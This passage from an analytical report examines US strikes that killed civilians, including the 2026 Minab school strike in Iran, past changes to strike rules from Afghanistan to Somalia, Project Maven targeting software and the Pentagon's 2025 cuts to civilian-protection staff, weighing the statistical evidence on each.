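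The finding rests on "reasonable grounds to believe", a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction. A court would also have to establish what particular people knew, and international courts have differed over whether recklessness is enough for such a crime. The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also covers Iran's crackdown on protesters, and used satellite images, videos and munitions analysis. It had no access to American planners, and according to Shalev, investigators wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

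For that reason, the finding of recklessness is weaker than the finding that the United States failed to verify the target. The damage, the identity of the missile and the visible signs of a school are enough to support a failure to verify. Recklessness depends on commanders' state of mind, and the best public evidence of that is CNN's account of the bypassed alerts. An alert on the school's own file would strongly support a finding of recklessness. A general notice that much of the list needed rechecking would show that commanders accepted a risk, but not that they knew how serious it was for this building.

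American officials have said that their forces follow the law of armed conflict. The American test for distinction requires a belief that is both honest and reasonable, and Trump's remark in June that "nobody did that on purpose" addresses only honesty. It is less clear that the belief was reasonable, because the Americans' images probably showed the playground and, if CNN's sources are right, commanders had been warned that their information was old.

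### The Pentagon's inquiry and the delayed intelligence review

A US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. A preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which was to include interviews with everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. A general from outside CENTCOM led the investigation.

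CNN's sources said the general's findings reached CENTCOM in April, but an official said the causes needed further study because the mistakes went back years (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June the inquiry was reportedly in its final stages (KABC, *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By 17 September the Pentagon had published none of them, and the administration had not formally accepted responsibility.

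A separate intelligence review had not begun by early July. The military normally assesses a strike's damage in three stages. The first two, which cover whether the weapon hit its target and what it damaged, took place within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, study all the available intelligence to determine what happened and how it affected the wider operation. Military leaders did not order the third stage, and officials told CNN that skipping it was unprecedented for such a notable strike.

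CNN's sources gave conflicting reasons. One said the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when an assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The first reason would justify a delay until April, when the general submitted the findings, but not the three months that followed. None of these sources mentioned that the agency had supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own mistake, which was a sound reason to involve someone else.

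CENTCOM meanwhile let only a few officers read the investigators' interviews. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran, probably from the same database, could not read their colleagues' accounts of how a school came to be in it.

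## What happened when earlier strike rules were tightened or loosened

The United States has changed its strike rules often enough since 2009 to allow some comparisons, although they can't show how the Minab strike would have gone with a full staff of advisers. It limited air strikes in Afghanistan in 2009 and drone strikes in Pakistan around 2011, then loosened its rules in several wars from late 2016. Researchers can treat such a change as a natural experiment if the strikes before and after it are otherwise alike. Wartime strikes rarely are, because commanders tend to change the rules when the fighting is also changing.

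Several of the changes combined a limit on strikes with an oversight office, which makes it hard to know which one caused any drop in civilian harm. Either can exist without the other. A general can forbid air strikes on houses without hiring anyone to count the dead, and an office that counts the dead may have no power to forbid strikes.

Total deaths alone cannot show whether forces are striking more carefully, so it helps to split the toll into two parts:

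civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

### Afghanistan: a stricter directive and a better count

In 2008 international forces caused 828 civilian deaths in Afghanistan, 39 per cent of the total, according to War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*. Their commanders had already tried to prevent such deaths with approval rules in 2005 and tactical directives in 2007 and 2008, according to Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which the researcher Larry Lewis wrote for the Pentagon's Joint Staff. None of these measures stopped the worst incidents. The Pentagon began a more serious effort after an air strike at Bala Baluk killed many civilians in May 2009.

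General Stanley McChrystal took over the NATO-led force, ISAF, and issued a stricter directive on 2 July 2009. He told leaders to "scrutinize and limit" air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. Troops kept the right to defend themselves, but McChrystal acknowledged that restraint would sometimes put them in more danger.

Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, compared civilian casualties before and after the directive, using records from ISAF's civilian casualty tracking cell. They divided the number of civilians killed or wounded by the number of combat incidents to account for changes in the amount of fighting. ISAF caused about 0.04 civilian casualties per incident before the directive and 0.02 after it. The figure for insurgents stayed at about 0.15, which suggests that the war had not simply become safer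 for civilians.

The fall began in late May, however, about five weeks before the directive. Felter and Shapiro attribute the early start to ISAF's leaders, who were already stressing the issue, so the leaders' attention may have mattered more than the document. Some of the fall may also be an effect of averaging. Felter and Shapiro plot a four-week average, which a very deadly incident raises for only four weeks. If their data include Bala Baluk, it would have dropped out of the average around the beginning of June.

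Total casualties fell less than the rate did. In the year after the directive, casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28 per cent, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. *Protecting Civilians in Gaza* (2023), published by CNA, the research organisation where Lewis worked, reports that harm caused by American and international forces fell by 20 per cent in the first year. The figures probably differ because they cover different forces and kinds of harm.

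The tracking cell's contribution is harder to judge. Reliable counts of civilian casualties in Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, and Lewis reports that they required new procedures and dedicated staff. No reliable count was therefore available for the directives of 2007 and 2008. When Lewis's team later compared several directives, the most effective were those that addressed the causes of casualties. Some of the others had accidentally removed non-lethal ways of stopping people. Without a reliable count, commanders would have had trouble telling a useful directive from a harmful one.

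The *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), for which Lewis was the lead analyst, found that no one in the Pentagon was responsible for examining the problem of civilian casualties as a whole, and described its own data as ranging from robust to nonexistent. Gregory's *Calibrating violence* (2022) is more critical of the counting, arguing that the coalition tried to turn casualty figures into a weapon of war. Even on that view, the figures influenced how much force commanders used.

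In July 2010, McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, partly reversed the rule. He gave the protection of troops and civilians equal weight and barred junior commanders from adding their own restrictions. The tracking cell stayed, and became a larger mitigation team in 2011, so this period offers a rough test of the office without the strictest version of the rule. *Recounting the Dead* (Shortland, Sari and Nader, 2019) found that ISAF-caused casualties still fell between 2010 and 2013, though air and ground operations followed different patterns. This is some evidence that the counting and the training based on it had an effect separate from the rule's. But Petraeus also told troops to redouble their efforts to spare civilians, and ISAF was handing more of the fighting to Afghan forces.

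Neither the rule nor the office prevented every disaster. In PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis described a 2010 strike carried out after the stricter directive. Special forces knew that enemy fighters lay in a certain direction, so they searched that way with a drone and found three vehicles. Aircraft attacked the vehicles and killed dozens of civilians. Common Dreams (2013) reported that Lewis also studied the year from mid-2010 and found that drone strikes in Afghanistan were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause civilian casualties per engagement than strikes by other aircraft. If crews under the same general's directives could differ that much, the directives were only one of the factors that affected civilian casualties.

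### Did restraint cost the campaign?

Lewis concluded that the Afghan measures had "no apparent cost to mission effectiveness" and did not increase friendly casualties. Many soldiers disagreed. A Ranger officer told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that came under fire from a thick-walled compound. One Ranger was seriously wounded, and the platoon's grenades and anti-tank rounds could not stop the shooting. The platoon asked a helicopter for a missile strike, but commanders refused and told the Rangers to withdraw.

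Felter and Shapiro accept that the limits also protected the Taliban, and think this probably contributed to a large rise in total civilian deaths that year, most of which insurgents caused. By their figures, insurgents caused about 150 civilian casualties per 1,000 combat incidents both before and after the directive, while the number ISAF caused fell from about 40 to 20. The combined rate therefore fell from about 190 to 170. If restraint led to 12 per cent more combat, as many civilians would have been hurt as before.

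Restraint may instead have reduced the fighting. Shapiro and Felter had earlier studied, with two other researchers, the attacks that followed civilian casualties. Shapiro said in a talk reported by RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that avoiding two incidents that harmed civilians meant one fewer attack in an average Afghan district over the next six weeks. In Helmand Province, avoiding ten incidents meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty. In Iraq, the two men and their colleagues found that people gave the coalition fewer tips in the week after it harmed civilians.

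These figures support Lewis, but they do not resolve the Ranger's complaint. The study estimated what troops gained from harming fewer civilians, but not how many troops died because a commander refused them an air strike. The gain also depends on local people being able to tell soldiers where the bombs are, which is not possible in every kind of war. Felter and Shapiro write that in wars between states, civilian casualties do little to stop an army from taking ground. That partly supports David Deptula, the retired general who argued that lessons from counterinsurgency apply poorly to a war with China or Russia. It gives no reason to tolerate mistaken identity in either kind of war.

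### "Near certainty" in Pakistan

The most ambitious attempt to measure the effect of a strike rule concerns American drone strikes in Pakistan. In May 2013 President Obama announced that strikes outside declared war zones would require near certainty about the target's identity and that no civilians would be hurt. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat, and capture had to be infeasible. The earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", allowed for some civilian deaths.

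Bennett-Jones, writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reported that 371 strikes before Obama's speech announcing the standard had killed between 416 and 953 civilians, and that the next 42 strikes had killed between none and six. But the standard was in use before the speech. For *Double Standards* (2021), Raman, Lushenko and Kreps interviewed officials who had applied it and concluded that it took effect around July 2011.

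The study used regression discontinuity in time, which fits one line to monthly civilian deaths before a chosen date and another to deaths after it, then measures the gap between the lines on that date. If deaths had been declining steadily for some other reason, the lines would meet. The study found a gap of about 12 deaths a month, or two per strike, but no similar gap in the number of strikes, the number of fighters killed or the weather, none of which the new standard should have changed abruptly.

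Simple averages from the preprint's data also suggest that strikes became more careful. Before July 2011 there were 5.2 strikes and 11.9 civilian deaths a month, or 2.3 deaths per strike. Afterwards there were 3.2 strikes and 1.7 civilian deaths a month, or about 0.5 per strike. If only the number of strikes had fallen, there would still have been about seven civilian deaths a month. These rates are approximate because the preprint gives a total of 351 strikes in one place and monthly data that add up to 430 in another.

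The estimate is less certain than it first appears. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if a gap at least that large would appear less than 5 per cent of the time when nothing had changed. In the most cautious of the three calculations Raman and colleagues report, that chance is 6.9 per cent for monthly deaths and 10 per cent for deaths per strike. With a window of four years on each side of the date, it rises to 14 and 23 per cent. When the researchers analysed strikes individually instead of by month, they found no clear break.

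The date is a bigger problem, because no public document shows that the standard took effect in July 2011. The researchers chose that month partly because a statistical search found a break in the casualty data there. Picking the biggest drop in a series and then testing it will tend to show a large drop. Their totals also fit a more gradual change, with about 12 deaths a month until July 2011, four a month from then until the speech, and 0.2 a month afterward.

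Other things changed in Pakistan too. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that by then the United States had killed many of the most dangerous militants, and that those who remained may have changed their behaviour in ways that let crews be more patient. Drone technology was also improving, though they argue that better drones spare civilians only if the rules require crews to use them that way. This is plausible, but their data cannot show it. American special forces had also killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011, and the resulting quarrel between the two governments gave Washington separate reasons to avoid further outrage.

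They also estimate that the standard saved 320 civilian lives, assuming that without it, later strikes would have been as deadly as Obama's earlier ones. The estimate therefore restates the same drop as a count of lives saved and adds no evidence about what caused it.

Lushenko, Raman and Kreps later wrote in *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes*, an article for West Point, that counterterrorism strikes involve no trade-off between sparing civilians and security. However, their study measured deaths, not how many attacks the surviving militants went on to carry out. Deaths of supposed fighters also fell by almost half after July 2011, from an average of about 32 a month to 17, although there was no sudden drop at that date.

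All these figures depend on who is counted as a civilian. The Bureau relied on press reports and official statements about places that few reporters could visit. CNA found that open sources on Pakistan indicated more civilian casualties than American officials admitted.

The Pakistan case is mainly evidence about the effect of a rule. The "near certainty" standard led intelligence officers, lawyers and the staff who estimated collateral damage to examine each strike more closely, and senior officials had to approve the result. Nothing in the study suggests that a separate civilian-protection office played any part.

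### Looser rules in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria

The Pentagon relaxed its rules for air strikes in Afghanistan in 2017. Neta Crawford, of the Costs of War project at Brown University, calculated that civilian deaths from international forces' air strikes rose by about 330 per cent between 2016 and 2019, to about 4.3 times the 2016 level. The US Air Force's count of weapons released there rose 5.6-fold over the same years, from 1,337 to 7,423, so deaths per weapon fell by more than a fifth.

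The extra deaths came from extra bombing, and each bomb killed slightly fewer civilians on average than before. The looser rules may still have caused the increase, because they let commanders attack targets that they would previously have left alone. But the United States was also bombing more heavily to push the Taliban into negotiations, and might have done so under the old rules.

The main change in Iraq and Syria was that, from late 2016, the American-led coalition let officers closer to the fighting approve more strikes without going through a distant headquarters. Delegation gives fewer people a chance to spot a mistake, but it does not have to lower the standard of proof. An officer near the front may know more about a street than a general does. The Intercept (2023) reports that both military and independent estimates of civilian casualties rose sharply in these wars after President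 Trump relaxed the rules in 2017.

The change in who could approve strikes came just before the fighting moved into the crowded streets of western Mosul and then Raqqa, where the same bomb would endanger more people regardless of who approved it. To separate the effect of delegation from that of city fighting, researchers would have to compare strikes from the same city and the same weeks that officers of different ranks had approved, but no public data set records who approved each strike.

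One strike in Syria combined local approval with AI. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most of their sensors were pointed at the compound. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander ordered an attack. According to the survivor, the three men inside were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the survivor lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of its second review.

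If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people then mistook it for a hostile one. Without the detection, there might have been no attack. An algorithm can be accurate at its task and still increase the number of strikes on civilians.

### Somalia: looser rules, then Maven

Somalia is the only country with a published comparison of civilian deaths before and after Maven arrived. The software reached the American base at Baledogle in December 2017. Shabibi, working with Airwars, compared alleged American strikes in the two years before and after that month. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes the investigation and gives the figures from which the rates and ratios below are calculated.

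| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.39 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.16 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.32 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 or more |

Civilian deaths rose 3.16-fold because there were 2.39 times as many strikes and each killed 1.32 times as many civilians on average. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and the other 19 from the higher toll per strike.

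The higher toll per strike may be partly or wholly due to chance. The rates of one in seven earlier strikes and one in five later ones represent only about nine and 31 strikes. With so few cases, a difference at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed. This weakens both the claim that Maven made strikes less accurate and the claim that it made them more accurate. Shabibi found no evidence for the second claim, though Palantir told him that its technology is critical to protecting civilians.

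A change in policy is the obvious rival explanation. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which lifted the near-certainty requirement. Donald Bolduc, who then led American special operations in Africa, said in The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* that the standard of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". US Africa Command (AFRICOM) carried out 14 air strikes in Somalia in 2016, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019.

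Strikes had already increased sharply by the end of March 2017, according to The Intercept's 2023 investigation, so Maven cannot have started the rise. Maven could have sustained it, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. The looser rules also applied during the last nine months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even less clear. It would help to split the data into the periods before March 2017, from March to December, and after Maven arrived. A jump in deaths per strike in March would suggest that the rules were responsible, while a jump in December would suggest Maven or something else that changed that winter.

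Several other things changed. Authority to approve strikes moved down to ground commanders, which a former strike cell analyst called "a massive difference". An intelligence source said commanders in the task force running the drone strikes competed for high body counts in 2017 and 2018. The military also relied more on private contractors.

For example, a strike on 1 April 2018 hit a pickup truck near the town of El Buur. According to the Pentagon's investigation, which The Intercept obtained, the strike cell had argued about how many people were in the truck and had mistaken a woman for a man. After the first missiles, it fired again at what it took to be one survivor running away. The runner was Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, who was carrying her four-year-old daughter Mariam, and both died.

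The investigator mainly blamed time pressure, but the released pages don't explain the hurry. Some members of the team had no experience of analysing drone video, and one said the unit had lost many experienced people because of a contracting problem. The investigator still concluded that the strike had followed the rules of engagement. Maven had been in Somalia for four months, but nothing published shows whether it was involved.

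The near-certainty standard may have applied that day in some form. Sarah Harrison, a Pentagon lawyer at the time, told The Intercept that policy still required it. A later review under President Biden reportedly found that in some countries forces had applied it only to women and children, with a lower standard for men. Such a rule would not have protected Luul Mohamed, because the analysts believed she was a man. As at Minab, a limit on harming civilians had no effect because the people applying it did not know a civilian was there.

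AFRICOM had a team that assessed reports of civilian casualties, but between 2016 and 2019 the command evaluated 37 such reports from Somalia and Libya without interviewing a single civilian witness. It attributed this partly to a lack of access to areas controlled by the militant group al-Shabab. In early 2020 it acknowledged only two civilian deaths in Somalia, those of Luul and Mariam, while Airwars counted at least 71 since 2007. With so few confirmed deaths, the team could offer later strike cells few lessons. The command may also have recorded dead men as fighters by default. Its press release on another strike in 2018 called all four men killed terrorists. In an internal document obtained by The Intercept, however, AFRICOM assessed only two of them as armed and linked only three to al-Shabab.

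Airwars' count is also uncertain. Its minimum of 71 deaths covered 13 years, but the 2026 comparison gives at least 104 (25 + 79) in just four of those years. Either later research added deaths or the newer figures include weaker claims. This would not distort the comparison if it affected both periods equally, but journalists may have watched Somalia more closely after strikes increased. AFRICOM's data cannot resolve the uncertainty for the current campaign. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), AFRICOM has reported at least 104 strikes so far in 2026 but stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025.

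Shabibi writes that drawing firm conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely says which strikes used it. The military also had reasons for choosing Somalia. Maven's integration chief told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars, and Manson writes that mistakes carried less risk there. If the Pentagon sent untested software where it worried least about errors, civilians there might have been in more danger even without it.

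Splitting the toll in the same way for three of the changes shows how differently they worked:

| Change | Strikes | Deaths per strike | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, from July 2011 (monthly rates) | × 0.61 | × 0.23 | × 0.14 |
| Afghanistan, 2016 to 2019 (weapons, not strikes) | × 5.6 | × 0.77 | × 4.3 |
| Somalia, from December 2017 | × 2.39 | × 1.32 | × 3.16 |

Strikes in Pakistan killed far fewer people on average under the stricter standard. In the two wars with looser rules, more frequent attacks accounted for most or all of the increase in deaths. Limits may therefore affect how often a force attacks as much as how carefully it attacks.

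### Separating the rule, the office and the software

Sorting the cases by what each change included shows which combinations history has tried.

| Case | Limits on strikes | Office or advisers | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 2007–2008 | Early directives | No reliable count | Serious incidents continued |
| Afghanistan, 2009–2010 | Stricter directive | Tracking cell | Casualties per combat incident halved |
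| Afghanistan, 2010–2013 | Slightly looser directive | Tracking cell, then mitigation team | Casualties fell further |
| Pakistan, from about 2011 | Near certainty | No separate office reported | Deaths per strike fell by about three-quarters |
| Yemen, Saudi-led coalition | The coalition's own | American advisers | CNA estimates 30% fewer casualties |
| Somalia, 2017–2019 | Looser | Team assessing reports after strikes | Deaths per strike rose by about a third |

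Yemen is the closest of these to a test of advice alone, because the Americans could suggest changes to the Saudi-led coalition but could not veto its strikes. CNA credits the advice with the whole 30 per cent. A before-and-after comparison of casualties would not justify that, because the fighting and the pressure on Saudi Arabia from other governments were also changing. Pakistan suggests that a strict rule can work without a special office. The early Afghan directives suggest that a weaker rule without a reliable count may achieve little. But each row describes a different war, so none is a proper comparison for another.

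A causal claim needs a group of strikes that the change did not affect. The standard design is called difference-in-differences:

effect = change where the new measure applied − change over the same period where it did not

In an invented example, deaths per strike rise from 0.40 to 0.52 in a command that receives new targeting software, and from 0.38 to 0.48 in one that does not. The software's effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. The other 0.10 comes from whatever affected both commands, such as looser rules. This calculation is valid only if both rates would have changed by the same amount without the software, which researchers can check by comparing how the rates changed in earlier years.

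Raman and colleagues call this their ideal approach. They considered comparing Pakistan with Afghanistan but lacked the data. For Maven, Iraq and Syria are poor comparisons with Somalia because Shabibi reports that the software reached all three countries in the same month. Yemen might be a better one, since the same task force ran drone strikes there. If Yemen's rules changed at about the same time as Somalia's and Maven arrived later, the difference in civilian harm between the two countries would help to isolate the software's effect. The Pentagon would have to disclose when each unit began using Maven. The same outside organisation should also count casualties in both countries, so that a change in reporting is not mistaken for a change in harm. Gaza has no such comparison group, because the Israeli military loosened its approval limits and expanded its use of AI at almost the same time.

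The test would also need many more strikes than Somalia had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from one harmful strike in seven to one in five, researchers would need about 680 strikes in each group. Airwars' comparison has only 217 in total. The 2026 Iran campaign, with more than 13,000 targets, was large enough, but researchers could use it only if the military recorded which targets AI had proposed and which ones people had checked again.

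An armed force could make this comparison itself by introducing new software to its commands in random order. If it has too few civilian-protection advisers to examine every planned target, it could also randomly choose which files they review, after setting aside for checking any with an obvious warning sign. No target would get less scrutiny than it does now. Reviewed and unreviewed targets would be subject to the same limits, so any difference in wrong targets removed or civilians killed would measure what the advisers add to those limits.

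## What followed the Pentagon's cuts to civilian-protection staff

In 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the staff of its civilian-protection programme (CHMR). Over the next year and a half American forces bombed Yemen, Somalia and Iran, and the number of civilians they killed rose sharply. Whether the cuts contributed to the rise depends partly on how much of the programme was working when the cuts began.

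### What existed when the cuts began

The DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated the programme from October 2024 to September 2025, a period in which it both grew and shrank. The 2022 action plan had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions over four fiscal years. The inspectors concluded that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four, though an appendix to their report lists six and five. The Pentagon had not fully completed any by the end of September 2025, when the plan was due to finish.

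"Mostly complete" is a generous rating. An action was rated "mostly complete" if more than half of the commands and offices responsible had finished their part or were expected to finish by the deadline. An objective got the same rating if more than half of its actions did. At the extreme, an objective could be "mostly complete" with little more than a quarter of the assigned work done or expected by the deadline.

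The programme had made the most progress on rules and training. The Pentagon had issued a department-wide policy in 2023, and in mid-2024 the Joint Staff updated eight manuals, including the one on targeting. The Army had reopened its school for red teams, and most commands had set up cells to assess reports of civilian harm. The Intercept reported that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had trained 212 people from the commands, intelligence agencies and other departments.

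The Pentagon had made less progress on the work that could change a strike. The inspectors found that the commands' intelligence products still lacked information about civilians' surroundings. Only three of the ten commands could show that they had even partly covered the subject in their operational or contingency plans. Africa Command had written civilian-harm concepts into several plans, but the others, including Central Command, said their work was still in progress and would follow the normal update cycle. That weakens the argument that a full staff would have found the Minab school, because Central Command, which later bombed it, had not finished this step in early 2025.

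The Joint Staff had also not set how confident an officer must be in a positive identification before attacking. It had standardised only the words analysts use to express confidence. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for consistent wording. That may be a fair reading of the plan, but commands could still use the same words and apply different standards to the same evidence.

### Faults that came before the cuts

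Some of the inspectors' harshest criticism concerned the period before 2025. A steering committee of senior officials was supposed to run the programme, but it did not settle which office was responsible for each action until December 2024, the start of the plan's last year. Even then, it listed only "combatant commands" for some actions. Offices entered their own results in the tool the committee used to track progress, and an official in the Pentagon's policy office called the data incomplete and inaccurate. Policy officials refused the inspectors' requests to use the tool and to watch a committee meeting.

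Fourteen offices told the inspectors that they had trouble hiring and training qualified people. Few commands had practised using their assessment cells. A shared database of civilian harm was due to start operating on 1 October 2025. The Army had finished three of the database's five development stages, but people who tested it found it unusable.

The Joint Staff disputed much of this and asked the inspectors to delete five conclusions. It said that the committee had met quarterly and that its own staff had checked the commands' claims. The inspectors counted seven meetings between December 2022 and December 2024; a quarterly schedule would have meant nine. They kept their conclusions because the Joint Staff supplied no new evidence for its objections.

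The Joint Staff agreed with the inspectors about the effects of the cuts. Officials there and in the commands warned that losing the civilian-protection staff and money would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. In its comments on the draft, it asked the inspectors to attribute that warning to the Joint Staff instead of to the commands. These were professional judgements about the future, and the inspectors cite no strike that the civilian-protection staff had prevented.

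### What the Pentagon removed

In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army's leadership each sent Hegseth proposals to shrink or abolish the centre. He had announced no formal decision by April 2026, but many offices acted as if he had. One command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. An official at another did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. When the inspectors finished their work in September 2025, the steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors.

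Published staffing figures differ, mostly because they count different things:

| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | About 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 10, or 16 | 1, before some rehiring for Iran |
| Joint Special Operations Command | 3 | None |

ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, a figure most later reports repeat. The command had refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. A later ProPublica article, carried by Defense One, gives a full staff of 16, of whom the command said it needed at least nine. The larger number may include vacant posts. Hvylya, a news site summarising The Economist, says the team was working at a third of its earlier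 size, which would fit one remaining member plus the handful of refilled posts.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in Senate testimony that its civilian-protection office had been cut from ten employees to one, but said the other nine were still working on reducing civilian casualties, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut from 10 employees*. If they kept doing that work in other offices, the command lost less expertise than if they had left. But they would be less useful as a red team if they now reported to the people whose targets they were meant to question.

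Where the staff worked matters as much as how many there were, because an adviser writing training courses in Virginia cannot question a target file in Florida unless someone sends it. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026), 11 senators wrote that the Pentagon had closed the whole civilian-harm office at Joint Special Operations Command and removed specialists from the teams that develop targets. Hvylya reports that the heaviest losses at Central Command were among planners and people inside strike cells.

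Congress tried to preserve part of the programme. For fiscal 2026 it provided $11.6 million for "conflict operations analysis", according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report Revealing Violations*. That was 16 per cent of the $72.8 million the Pentagon had once estimated the plan would need, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon spent it on civilian protection. The Pentagon's $1.5 trillion request for fiscal 2027 appears to contain no dedicated money for this work. Allam and Rose (2026), in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*, reported that the United States also did not attend a multinational meeting on protecting civilians in war in September 2026, part of an effort it had helped to found.

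The Pentagon may reverse some of the cuts. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, its policy chief, proposed restoring 70 posts, about 35 per cent of the original programme. Nine commanders had asked to keep the same share a year earlier. The Army wanted to close the centre, and Colby's plan would move it to the Joint Staff, which wanted to keep it open.

### An AI assistant with fewer people behind it

While the centre was losing staff, it was developing a prototype AI assistant, according to its unreleased annual report, which The Intercept obtained. The assistant is built on AskSage, a platform the Army already uses for other tasks. During an operation, it helps staff analyse data about an area's civilians and the services they rely on. Some coverage gives the mistaken impression that it investigates deaths after strikes.

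The claimed time saving of 97 per cent would let one person do in an hour what used to take about 33 hours. If the quality held up, that could make up for many lost analysts in this one task. But the assistant can only analyse data that somebody has collected, and the Pentagon cut the teams that collected it. For example, a summary of a map last updated in 2024 will leave out a clinic that opened in 2025, however quickly it is produced.

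The assistant is also no substitute for the abandoned database, which was meant to hold reports of past harm, investigations and lessons. The inspectors wrote that the centre needed the database for three of the nine purposes Congress had given the centre.

### The two laws

The Pentagon cannot simply end the programme, because two laws still require parts of it. A 2018 law requires the Pentagon to put a senior civilian official in charge of a policy on civilian casualties. The official must ensure that the policy covers certain subjects, such as a public way to report deaths, and that the department follows it. The second law requires the defense secretary to operate the centre. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that law.

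Colby told the inspectors that naming the official was enough to satisfy the first law. They replied that the official must also "develop, coordinate, and oversee compliance with" the policy. Colby refused to write a plan to comply with the two laws, but promised to review the centre by the end of January 2026 and the policy by the end of that year. In May 2026 the inspectors still listed their recommendations as unresolved.

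The inspectors wrote that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its policy because it lacks many of the people and tools meant to carry it out. Just Security's article goes further, describing them as having found the Pentagon in violation of the law. The law requires a policy with certain contents but does not set a minimum number of staff, so a centre with nine people may be legal and still be too small to do its job.

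### Yemen, 2025

The first large campaign after the cuts began was Operation Rough Rider, against the Houthi movement in Yemen. It ran from 15 March to 6 May 2025. The Yemen Data Project, which tracks air raids in the country, counted 339 American strikes and at least 238 civilians killed, 24 of them children.

Yemen offers the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because the United States and Britain had already bombed the same enemy there from January 2024 to January 2025, under President Biden. The Yemen Data Project counted 21 civilian deaths in that earlier campaign. The Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights and the Pentagon also published figures for both periods. For *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026), Mwatana sent staff to several of the strike sites and interviewed 59 survivors, relatives and other witnesses. The Pentagon's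 figures come from its annual reports to Congress, which cover all American operations in a calendar year. Singh and Ali (2026) compare its worldwide count of two civilians killed in 2024 with 153 in 2025, all of them in Yemen.

| Count | Killed, earlier period | Killed, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen Data Project | 21 | 238 | 11 |
| Mwatana for Human Rights | 5 | 208 | 42 |
| Pentagon, all countries | 2 | 153 | 77 |

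Airwars, a fourth source, counted at least 224 deaths in the 2025 campaign, compared with 258 in the previous 23 years of American action in Yemen, according to Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025*. The four totals for 2025 are fairly close, but the ratios differ widely because the earlier counts are so small. If Mwatana had missed five deaths in the first campaign, its ratio would fall from 42 to 21. The Yemen Data Project's elevenfold rise is the most conservative estimate of the three.

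More strikes cannot explain a rise of that size. If each strike had been as deadly as before, the earlier campaign would have needed only about 30 strikes to kill 21 people:

339 × (21 ÷ 238) ≈ 30

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports 930 strikes, but the Yemen Data Project, which must define a strike differently, counted fewer than 339. Each strike killed many more civilians on average than before, so something other than the number of strikes must have changed.

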